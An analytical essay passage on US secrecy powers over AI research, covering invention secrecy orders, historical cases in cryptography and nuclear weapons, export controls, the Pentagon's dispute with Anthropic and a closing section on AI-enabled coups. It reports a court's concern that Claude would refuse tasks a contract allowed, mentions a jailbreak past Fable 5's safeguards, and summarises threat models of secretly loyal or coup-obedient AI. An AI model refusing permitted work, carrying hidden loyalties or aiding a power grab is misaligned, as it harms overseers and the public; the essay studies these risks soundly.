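The act does not forbid applicants from using their own inventions. It requires the Commissioner to order that the invention "be kept secret" and to withhold the patent, and its penalties apply to disclosure and unlicensed foreign filing. The USPTO's standard order likewise forbids applicants from publishing the invention or revealing it to anyone who did not already know about it.

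According to a description quoted by Fischer and colleagues, secrecy orders often prevent inventors from selling or licensing their technology to anyone but the government. That is a problem for the inventor of a radar system, because a buyer could take it apart and learn how it works. But paying users of an AI model see its answers but not the method used to train it, so a developer could probably train its next model with the secret method and sell access as usual. Releasing an open-weight model would be riskier if experts could work out the method from it.

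The order could still hinder the developer's work, because the standard wording also forbids telling company employees who did not know about the invention before the order. If 30 researchers knew about the method, the company would need permission to involve 200 more. A Type 1 order is much less restrictive, since it allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes within the limits of export law. A Type 2 order could require secure storage and cleared staff, which would be difficult to arrange across ordinary commercial data centres. An agency could therefore slow the method's use by refusing permits, although the act gives it no power to ban that use.

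In the mildest case, the order would mainly hold back the developer's competitors. They could otherwise read the application after 18 months and might use the method without anyone noticing. Under the order, they would have to find the method themselves or wait until ordinary progress gave them the same saving, after about 27 months. If they waited, the developer's advantage would last about nine months longer. The order would also give researchers who leave for a competitor a much stronger reason to stay silent than an ordinary confidentiality agreement does.

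The drawback for the developer is that it cannot get a patent while the order lasts. If it could have enforced the patent, the order may leave it worse off, because a competitor that rediscovers the method can use it freely in the meantime. Once the government lifts the order, however, patent law adds the lost time to the end of the patent's term. The developer could then claim royalties on a method that its competitors had come to depend on.

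Meanwhile, officials would know how the method works. The act exempts government officers acting within their authority from its prohibitions, and it lets the government use the invention in return for compensation. An order therefore lets the government see some of a developer's research while keeping it from the public.

### What the government would owe

An applicant can claim compensation for the harm an order causes and for the government's use of the invention. The right to claim begins when the USPTO finds that it would have granted the patent if not for the order. The agency that requested the order can settle the whole claim. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest.

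Suppose three competitors would each have saved $900 million a year with the training method and paid a tenth of that for a licence. The developer would lose $270 million a year in fees. If the agency accepted this figure but the two sides couldn't settle, the agency could pay up to $202.5 million, and the developer would have to sue for the other $67.5 million.

Inventors subject to secrecy orders have rarely received much compensation. Government lawyers often argue that there is no evidence the invention would have earned anything, which is hard to disprove when nobody was allowed to sell it. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

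One rare exception is a settlement with Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a couple who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They applied for a patent in 2007, sued the Air Force in 2014, and settled for $63,000 in December 2015. A frontier developer would have better evidence of harm than they did, because its competitors spend known sums on training. But if the developer kept using the method itself, the government could argue that the order had done it little harm.

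### Are AI developers still open about their research?

Fischer and colleagues concluded in 2021 that secrecy orders would probably play a "quite limited" role in AI. They ranked the orders sixth of ten tools by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security, and thought extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis. Their reasons were that the orders cover only patent applications, that researchers put new results online almost immediately, and that the field had a culture of open publication. Even Apple, which had been unusually secretive, had a website about its AI research.

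The last of these reasons is much weaker today. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, the computing power behind it or how it had trained the model. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review are another sign of this secrecy. Other developers are still fairly open. DeepSeek published the method behind V3, and university researchers still publish theirs.

The conclusion holds anyway, because secrecy orders fail with both kinds of developer. Open developers publish their methods before officials could stop them, and closed developers don't need to send theirs to the USPTO. The change does matter for containment, because the government could learn a lot about frontier research from papers in 2021 and now has to rely more on what companies choose to tell it. The act can't replace that information, because it doesn't require companies to report inventions.

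Hardware is the main exception. Fischer and colleagues thought secrecy orders would work better on computer chips, since private companies do most chip research and publish little of it. Patents also make more sense for chips than for training methods, because a competitor can buy a chip and examine it. An order could reach a new processor that Google or Nvidia tried to patent, and delay its spread to other companies. The company that designed the chip could probably still use it in its own data centres.

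### Publishing before filing

Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose main changes to patent law took effect in 2013, made secrecy orders less effective. American inventors can disclose an invention up to a year before they apply without losing their right to a patent. The act extended this protection to inventions that the inventor had used or sold abroad. It also gave inventors a reason to disclose early, because somebody else's later disclosure of the same invention can't defeat their application. An inventor who uses these rules may publicly reveal a dangerous invention before the USPTO has seen it.

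The loophole exists, but it matters less to AI than Nestor suggests. The older law already allowed inventors to publish in any country up to a year before applying, and AI researchers mostly disclose their methods by publishing them. Companies that want patents in Europe or China also have a strong reason not to disclose their inventions before filing, because the rules on earlier disclosure are much stricter there. Trade secrecy leaves a larger gap that changing the disclosure rules wouldn't close.

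Nestor rejects a general repeal of the one-year period because it would harm hundreds of thousands of applicants, while secrecy orders affect about 15 private inventors a year. She would consider removing it only for inventions that might receive an order, and only if the government published more of its list so that inventors could tell whether theirs might be affected. Officials could object that even harmless entries might reveal a weakness when combined with other information. Nestor answers that Britain released a detailed list in 2008 with few redactions. But a clearer list might give AI developers another reason not to file, because it would show them which methods to keep as trade secrets.

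### Secrecy orders and free speech

A secrecy order is a prior restraint, meaning that it forbids speech in advance. In the *Pentagon Papers* case (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court said prior restraints face "a heavy presumption" against their validity and ruled for the newspapers. Nestor argues that if the government couldn't suppress secrets it had created itself, it should find it even harder to justify suppressing a private inventor's idea.

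The government's case for the act starts with the reason members of Congress gave in 1951 for keeping a power it had used in both world wars: "[i]nventions useful in war are made and developed during times of peace". A patent application is much more useful to an enemy than most speech, because the law requires it to explain how to build the invention. The Supreme Court has long accepted that the government may stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships, and instructions for a new weapon could do as much harm. The government can add that nobody has to apply for a patent.

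Under the Invention Secrecy Act, inventors who never apply for a patent may publish whatever they like, but those who do apply can lose that freedom for decades without knowing in advance that their work is sensitive. Nestor accepts that some threats are serious enough to justify a secrecy order, so the act as a whole may be constitutional. But she thinks a particular private inventor could still win a challenge to an order.

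It is hard to get a court to decide whether a secrecy order is lawful. The Damnjanovics argued that their order violated their right to free speech, but the Air Force lifted it before the court ruled. The judge held in 2015 that because their injury was in the past, they could no longer ask for a declaration that the order was unlawful. An inventor who sues while the order is in force has to argue about technology that nobody may discuss in public, and the government may say that the evidence is a state secret. Courts can hear such cases behind closed doors, unless doing so would risk revealing military secrets.

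Nestor also relies on *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), in which an inventor asked a court to impose a secrecy order on his own method for enriching uranium. The court said the danger from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized" to let him sue. It was deciding whether Farag had suffered a personal injury, not whether the government could have kept the method secret, so the ruling gives little support to Nestor's view that it casts doubt on all secrecy orders.

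A frontier developer would be a stronger opponent than any of these inventors because it could pay for years of litigation. Fischer and colleagues expected large companies to challenge orders on valuable patents. The government could still avoid a ruling by lifting the order. Nestor proposes better ways for judges to review orders while the inventions are still secret, and a right to continue a free-speech case after the government lifts the order.

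### Rules in other countries

Many countries have similar laws, and the Federation of American Scientists lists agreements on secret patent applications between the United States and 15 of them. Britain can restrict publication of applications that might harm national security. Inventors under a mild American secrecy order can usually file there too. China requires a secrecy review before anyone files a patent application abroad for an invention made in China.

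Japan goes further than the United States. Under a 2022 law whose patent rules took effect in May 2024, an applicant needs permission even to use their own invention once the government has designated it. A Japanese order could therefore stop a developer from training models with its own method, but only if the developer had applied for a patent on it. Japan also publishes the technical fields it screens, much as Nestor recommends.

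## What did secrecy do to earlier technologies?

Since 1940 the US government has tried to keep three large bodies of technical knowledge secret. Its secrecy orders kept thousands of wartime inventions out of public view until 1945, as intended. It failed to keep cryptography, the science of codes, secret. The basic ideas behind nuclear weapons got out within a few years, but most countries still can't build the weapons, largely because the materials are hard to get.

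### Secret patents in the Second World War

On 1 July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to keep inventions secret. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office then issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. At their height, these wartime orders covered more than half of the applications in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber. Between 2005 and 2015, the overall rate was about one order for every 5,000 applications.

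Any one of four wartime agencies could obtain a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. Inventors had no right of appeal. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

This sudden end helped Gross measure the effects of secrecy. He used government archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out inventions from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, because they stayed secret after 1945. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones about one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year.

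Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 usually stayed secret for only a few months. Leaving aside some statistical controls, he estimated

(S₄₅ − N₄₅) − (S₄₀ − N₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents that at least one later patent cited, N is the same share for other patents in the same technical class, and the subscripts give the year of filing.

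Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, inventions that were secret only briefly were about 13 percentage points more likely to lead to further inventions than those kept secret longer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 22. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had reviewed but left open. He also found no clear effect for research contractors, or for all companies taken together. Contractors could get permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers, which may be why they lost less.

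The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the country of one generation of follow-on inventions without ending whole lines of research. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, which leaves a gap in the citation data. So Gross also traced new technical words from wartime patent titles through later patents, and found a similar pattern.

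Secrecy also changed which fields companies worked in. Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications placed under secrecy orders. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in a company's chance of patenting anything in a field if orders had covered all its wartime applications there. If orders had covered half of them, the effect would be half as large.

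| Companies | 1946–1950 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −25 |
| Without wartime research contracts | −40 | −26 |
| With wartime research contracts | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No significant change | No significant change |

These companies may have stopped inventing in the affected fields, or they may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks the first explanation is more likely, because he expects large companies to switch to trade secrets more readily, yet small ones changed the most. In either case, the programme most affected small companies without a government customer. Gross adds that established companies can benefit from compulsory secrecy if it slows their competitors. A similar programme for AI might therefore burden the most powerful developers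 least.

The evidence on commercial use comes from one chemical company, Du Pont, which received more secrecy orders than any other company. Gross searched its product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues, but almost no terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. Other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so the public's loss is harder to judge than Du Pont's.

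The orders did keep technology out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from patent titles in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones before 1945, but their use jumped once the orders ended. The orders weren't solely responsible, because military classification was also in force during the war. Tracking published words also can't detect espionage. In 1944 the spy Julius Rosenberg gave the Soviet Union a proximity fuse, a device that explodes a shell near its target, before the American public knew that such fuses existed.

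### How the NSA lost control of cryptography

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States belonged almost entirely to the government. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the National Security Agency (NSA) has always been responsible for both intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones. Strong public codes make interception harder but also protect American banks and companies.

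In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a public line. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon turned the idea into a practical system, known as RSA after their initials. British government mathematicians had already found both methods by 1974 and kept them secret, but this did not stop the Americans from finding them without using classified material.

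In 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at its next conference might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the conference went ahead, although professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would defend them. The government took no action, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had been behind the letter.

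The government next used secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device designed by the computer scientist George Davida. Six months later, the Patent Office wrote to him that he could go to prison if he revealed how it worked. The letter gave no reason and didn't mention any way to appeal. Davida went public, his chancellor accused the NSA of obstructing academic freedom, and the government lifted the order in June 1978.

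Carl Nicolai and three partners applied for a patent the same month as Davida. Their "phasorphone" scrambled voices on radios and telephones and cost about $100, much less than similar devices. Time magazine reported that they had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA before the government blocked their patent. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the order blocking the patent arrived in April 1978, also without explanation.

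NSA officials disagreed about whether Nicolai's device needed protection. According to an internal history quoted in Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, neither the agency's research branch nor its communications security branch wanted to classify the device, but the operations branch disagreed. One official wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The government lifted the secrecy order in October 1978, after press coverage and protests. A U.S. House committee later found that invention secrecy still operated "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny".

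The NSA also tried to limit publication through research grants. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much academic research, let the agency review grant proposals on cryptography but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected to open publication of work by two of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to wait up to 60 days before publishing any results that might need classification, so that officials could review them. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a substitute.

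### Voluntary review of papers

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. A nine-member group of academics and NSA representatives considered making every author submit cryptography papers to the agency, but chose a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. If the NSA objected, authors could ask for a second opinion from a panel of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, and could still ignore the advice. Only Davida voted against the plan, which he feared would lead to compulsory review.

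By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein says everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Fischer and colleagues add that the agency sometimes helped researchers avoid secrecy orders or get them lifted. The system was workable partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA mainly feared that a breakthrough might reach a journal before the agency's reviewers could react.

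The system lasted about a decade. The best-known objection came near the end, in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox to suppress a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but the computer scientist John Gilmore spread copies over the internet, and the NSA withdrew its request.

Export controls were harder to avoid than voluntary review. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only weaker versions abroad, and many made only the weaker version to save money. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. Prosecutors investigated him for three years over a possible export violation before dropping the case. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, argued that the controls violated his right to publish code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to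 rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court decided.

Public cryptography spread because it needed only mathematics and ordinary computers, and because commercial demand kept growing. Foreign companies sold strong encryption too, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's own history centre, Bomgardner acknowledges that public-key methods now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use. Still, the controls left many products with weak encryption for years. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had also worked secretly to put weaknesses into commercial encryption systems.

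### Nuclear research and information that is born secret

The government controlled nuclear research much more tightly from the start. It paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the materials that can fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that made them. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons.

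The act created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 version defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released the data. Such data is restricted even if no official has stamped the document. This is the basis of the born-secret doctrine, under which an idea can be classified from the moment someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

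US atomic energy law became less strict as companies entered the field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, although only the government could own special nuclear material until 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission could also declassify whole categories of information at once. Under notices of 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on most new ways to enrich uranium until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities. The main enrichment methods, gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, were secret from the start.

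Secrecy did not keep the ideas behind the atomic bomb within the United States for long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs probably saved the Soviets a year or two, but Soviet scientists could have worked out the design without them. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within about three years.

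The bomb's materials were much harder to get than its design. Enriching uranium or making plutonium takes years of work, rare equipment and large plants that inspectors or satellites may notice. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because the materials are scarce and partly because treaties and American security guarantees discouraged others. The scarcity also gave those measures time to work.

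### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the bomb's main principle from public sources and interviews. The government argued that even if each fact was public, Morland had combined them into Restricted Data.

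Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the article in March 1979. He accepted that it was not a manual for building a bomb, but thought it might help a country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly limiting free speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could lead to nuclear war. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found government reports about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear bombs.

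The magazine appealed. On 16 September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court dismissed the case because nothing remained for it to decide.

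So no higher court has settled whether the government may treat private ideas as born secret. The free-speech claims of Bernstein and the Damnjanovics also ended without a lasting ruling, because the government relaxed its rules or lifted its order first. *The Progressive* could not publish its article for more than six months, under a law that might be unconstitutional. A delay of that length could matter more in AI, where open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in less time.

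### Why some secrets lasted

| Condition | Wartime inventions | Cryptography from the 1970s | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the research | Companies, some with government contracts | Universities, public grants and companies | The government, almost entirely |
| Who could do it | Many companies and inventors | A few dozen academics at first, later many programmers | Trained physicists could design a bomb, but only states could build one |
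| Need for scarce material | Varied, and the government controlled wartime supplies | None | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium |
| Who held the lead | Companies and the armed forces | The NSA at first, then increasingly public researchers | The government |
| How long secrecy held | Mostly until the orders ended in 1945 | A few months for the patents, longer for exports | A few years for the basic ideas, much longer for many details |

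Cryptography didn't stay secret, even though its researchers could have met in one lecture hall, because they had secure jobs, wanted to publish and didn't need the NSA's permission. Public money gave the government some influence over them, though MIT showed that a strong university could bargain. Wartime secrecy worked better because many companies depended on military customers and everyone could expect the secrecy to end with the war. Gross cautions that longer secrecy might have done much more damage.

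The scarcity of nuclear material was the most important factor in containing nuclear weapons, because it let the government contain the technology even after the ideas had spread. Government funding and an early lead also helped. Fischer and colleagues point out that the "born secret" rule was easier to introduce in 1946 because nuclear research was already secret and government-funded. Not all of these advantages apply to frontier AI, and they apply differently to its ideas, models and hardware.

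### AI ideas, model weights and chips

The ideas behind AI most closely resemble cryptography. Private companies pay for most of the leading research, and thousands of people around the world can understand and improve on it. One AI conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, about 200 times as many papers as the NSA's reviewers might have had to read in a year. The NSA could judge which papers were dangerous because it was an expert user of cryptography. No American agency is known to train frontier models, so officials would often need the developers' help to judge a new method.

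AI ideas are in some ways easier to keep secret than cryptographic ones. A mathematician could check RSA with pencil and paper, but researchers may need a large data centre to test whether a training method works at full scale. Frontier developers also want to keep their methods secret, whereas Diffie and Hellman wanted to publish theirs. A valuable method may therefore stay secret for months without a government order.

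Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easier to keep secret than ideas. A competitor can rediscover a method but not another model's exact weights, and customers can use a model without receiving them. But a thief can copy them, so they stay secret only as long as the developer's security holds. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Closed frontier models may be larger, but they are also stored as files that can be copied. Someone who stole the plans for an atomic bomb would still need plutonium for every bomb, whereas someone who stole a model the size of V3 could run it on one powerful server.

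Computing hardware comes closest to nuclear material. It depends on a few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. Governments can restrict it even if everyone knows how it works. But companies own the hardware and sell it for ordinary business use, and Fischer and colleagues reported in 2021 that industry performed 96% of American semiconductor research. The government doesn't have the monopoly on chips that it had on plutonium in 1946. Export licensing can keep chips from a foreign competitor, but it doesn't limit what an American developer does in its own data centres, and it may lengthen that developer's lead.

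## Would wider secrecy powers check AI companies or concentrate power in the state?

Invention secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, but the US government has stronger powers over what an AI developer may share and whom it must serve. Congress could add others, including, at the extreme, a government-run frontier AI project. Each would take some decisions away from a company, and most would give them to a few executive branch officials, who could then use a powerful model with little outside review.

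| Power | What it can make a developer do | What the government needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by contract | Limit work for the government to cleared staff and secure sites | The developer's agreement to the contract |
| Export control | Get a licence before giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals | A decision by officials under existing law |
| Defense Production Act order | Fill a government order before other customers' orders | An order from the President or an official acting for him |
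| Born-secret law for AI | Keep a whole class of research secret, whoever paid for it | A new law |
| Government-led project | Work under government direction, or hand over models and data centres | Contracts, or a new law and compensation |

### What each power can compel

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. They therefore can't classify a developer's own training method until the developer brings it into government work. A company that signs a classified contract has to use approved facilities and show that foreign owners can't influence the work. Fischer and colleagues note that classified projects give the government far more influence and access than ordinary research grants do. The order forbids officials from classifying information to restrain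 competition or hide a violation of law, but outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply, because they can't see the information.

Officials can impose export controls without the developer's consent. The controls also apply inside the United States, since telling a foreign national about a controlled technology counts as exporting it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Officials can still restrict a single company by letter, as they did in August 2022 when they required a licence for sales of Nvidia's fastest AI chips to China. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a company usually has to argue that officials exceeded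 their powers or violated the Constitution.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Deliberate refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine this power being useful for AI software, because the title mainly concerns scarce goods. They thought priority access to private data centres was a more realistic use.

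By February 2026, officials had a different use for the act in mind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in a public statement that the Defense Department had threatened to invoke it to make the company remove restrictions on its Claude models. He said the department had also threatened to declare Anthropic a security risk, and he called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. It's unclear whether the act allows the government to force such a change. A company may refuse a priority order for something it doesn't normally supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the department an unrestricted model. The department could have replied that it wanted the same software on different terms.

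A born-secret law would be the broadest of the secrecy powers and the hardest to write. Nuclear law could name plutonium and enriched uranium, but a training method that makes a model better at cyberattacks may also make it better at accounting. A narrow law would miss dangerous methods, and a broad one would make the daily work of thousands of programmers a state secret. Fischer and colleagues ranked the idea last of their ten tools. They expected researchers to challenge it as a violation of free speech and some companies to consider leaving the country. Like an invention secrecy order, a law that banned only disclosure would let the developer keep using its methods.

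### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched it. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside and outside the United States.

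CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

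The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials treated every developer the same way. Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small, but it could respond only to the evidence officials had shown it.

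The directive was far faster than any antitrust remedy but much weaker as a form of public control, because officials gave no public reasons and held no hearing beforehand. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The directive also left a large gap. As Anthropic described it, the order did not restrict American citizens, so the company's American researchers could presumably have kept using both models to build the next one.

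The order affected people who had no say in it, and a similar order could suddenly cut off a foreign government that relies on American models. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report published by am.ee, cites Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty.

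### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about how the department could use Claude. In a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said that the department demanded Claude for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, and that the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

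On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in two notices, each under a different procurement law. The label stops the department from using Claude and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy it.

Anthropic challenged the notices in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, writing that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department thought its contract allowed.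 He added that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but that the legal question was what the company did.

The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier's openly declared limits count as manipulation. The law covers the danger that someone might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to include such limits. In Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

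Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

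If the ruling stands, the department can exclude any supplier that enforces its own limits. That weakens one check on the military, although a supplier's veto is an odd check because nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide how the armed forces fight. The courts were a better check, since both sides had to give reasons and one judge ruled against the government within six months of the notices. A dispute inside a classified programme would be much harder to bring into open court.

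Anthropic could afford to refuse. At its October run rate, it takes in more than $200 million a day, so the whole contract was worth less than one day's revenue. The ban on contractors may cost it more. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would probably have given in.

### Arguments for a single national project

Some writers want the government to lead frontier development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to work through contracts and joint ventures more than through outright nationalisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence.

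A president probably couldn't simply take over a developer. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and that would be very expensive for a leading AI developer.

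Supporters of a national project worry most about theft. If four developers each run a 10% risk a year of losing their best model to a foreign spy agency, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). One project with the same security would have a 10% risk, and military-grade protection might lower it further. But a single project would hold everything worth stealing, so spies would concentrate on it. Government ownership doesn't guarantee good security, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

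A single project would also end the race between American developers. The project could slow down without any agreement between competitors, so it would avoid the antitrust problem with a joint pause. Congress would have only one director to question and one budget to cut. But foreign competitors would remain, and they might speed up if they saw the United States start a national project.

The claim that a public owner is more accountable depends on how much the public can see. Outsiders now learn about frontier AI from customers, departing employees, competitors' tests and reviews such as METR's. Classification would cut off most of these sources. When Congress was funding the Manhattan Project, only a few of its members knew what the project was for. A single project would also remove the rival developers that now expose each other's weaknesses and give unhappy researchers somewhere else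 to work.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, leaned against a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A project shared by several allied governments, like the European physics laboratory CERN, would reduce this danger if each government had its own access and could block misuse. But it would make decisions more slowly, and more people could leak its secrets.

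### How AI could make a coup easier

In the worst case, the people in charge of such a project could use it to take over the country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to try. The argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks.

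People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 military units to cooperate, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 1% (0.8²⁰). If AI systems that obey the plotters replace 15 of the units, only five units of people must obey, and the chance rises to about 33% (0.8⁵). Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what others do, but replacing people still removes possible refusals.

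Davidson and his co-authors describe this openly built-in obedience to an institution's leaders as one of three risk factors. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody secretly makes a model work for one person while it seems to serve everyone. Other developers or officials might then rely on the model without knowing whom it serves. The third is exclusive access, where a few senior people have capabilities that nobody else can match or even knows about.

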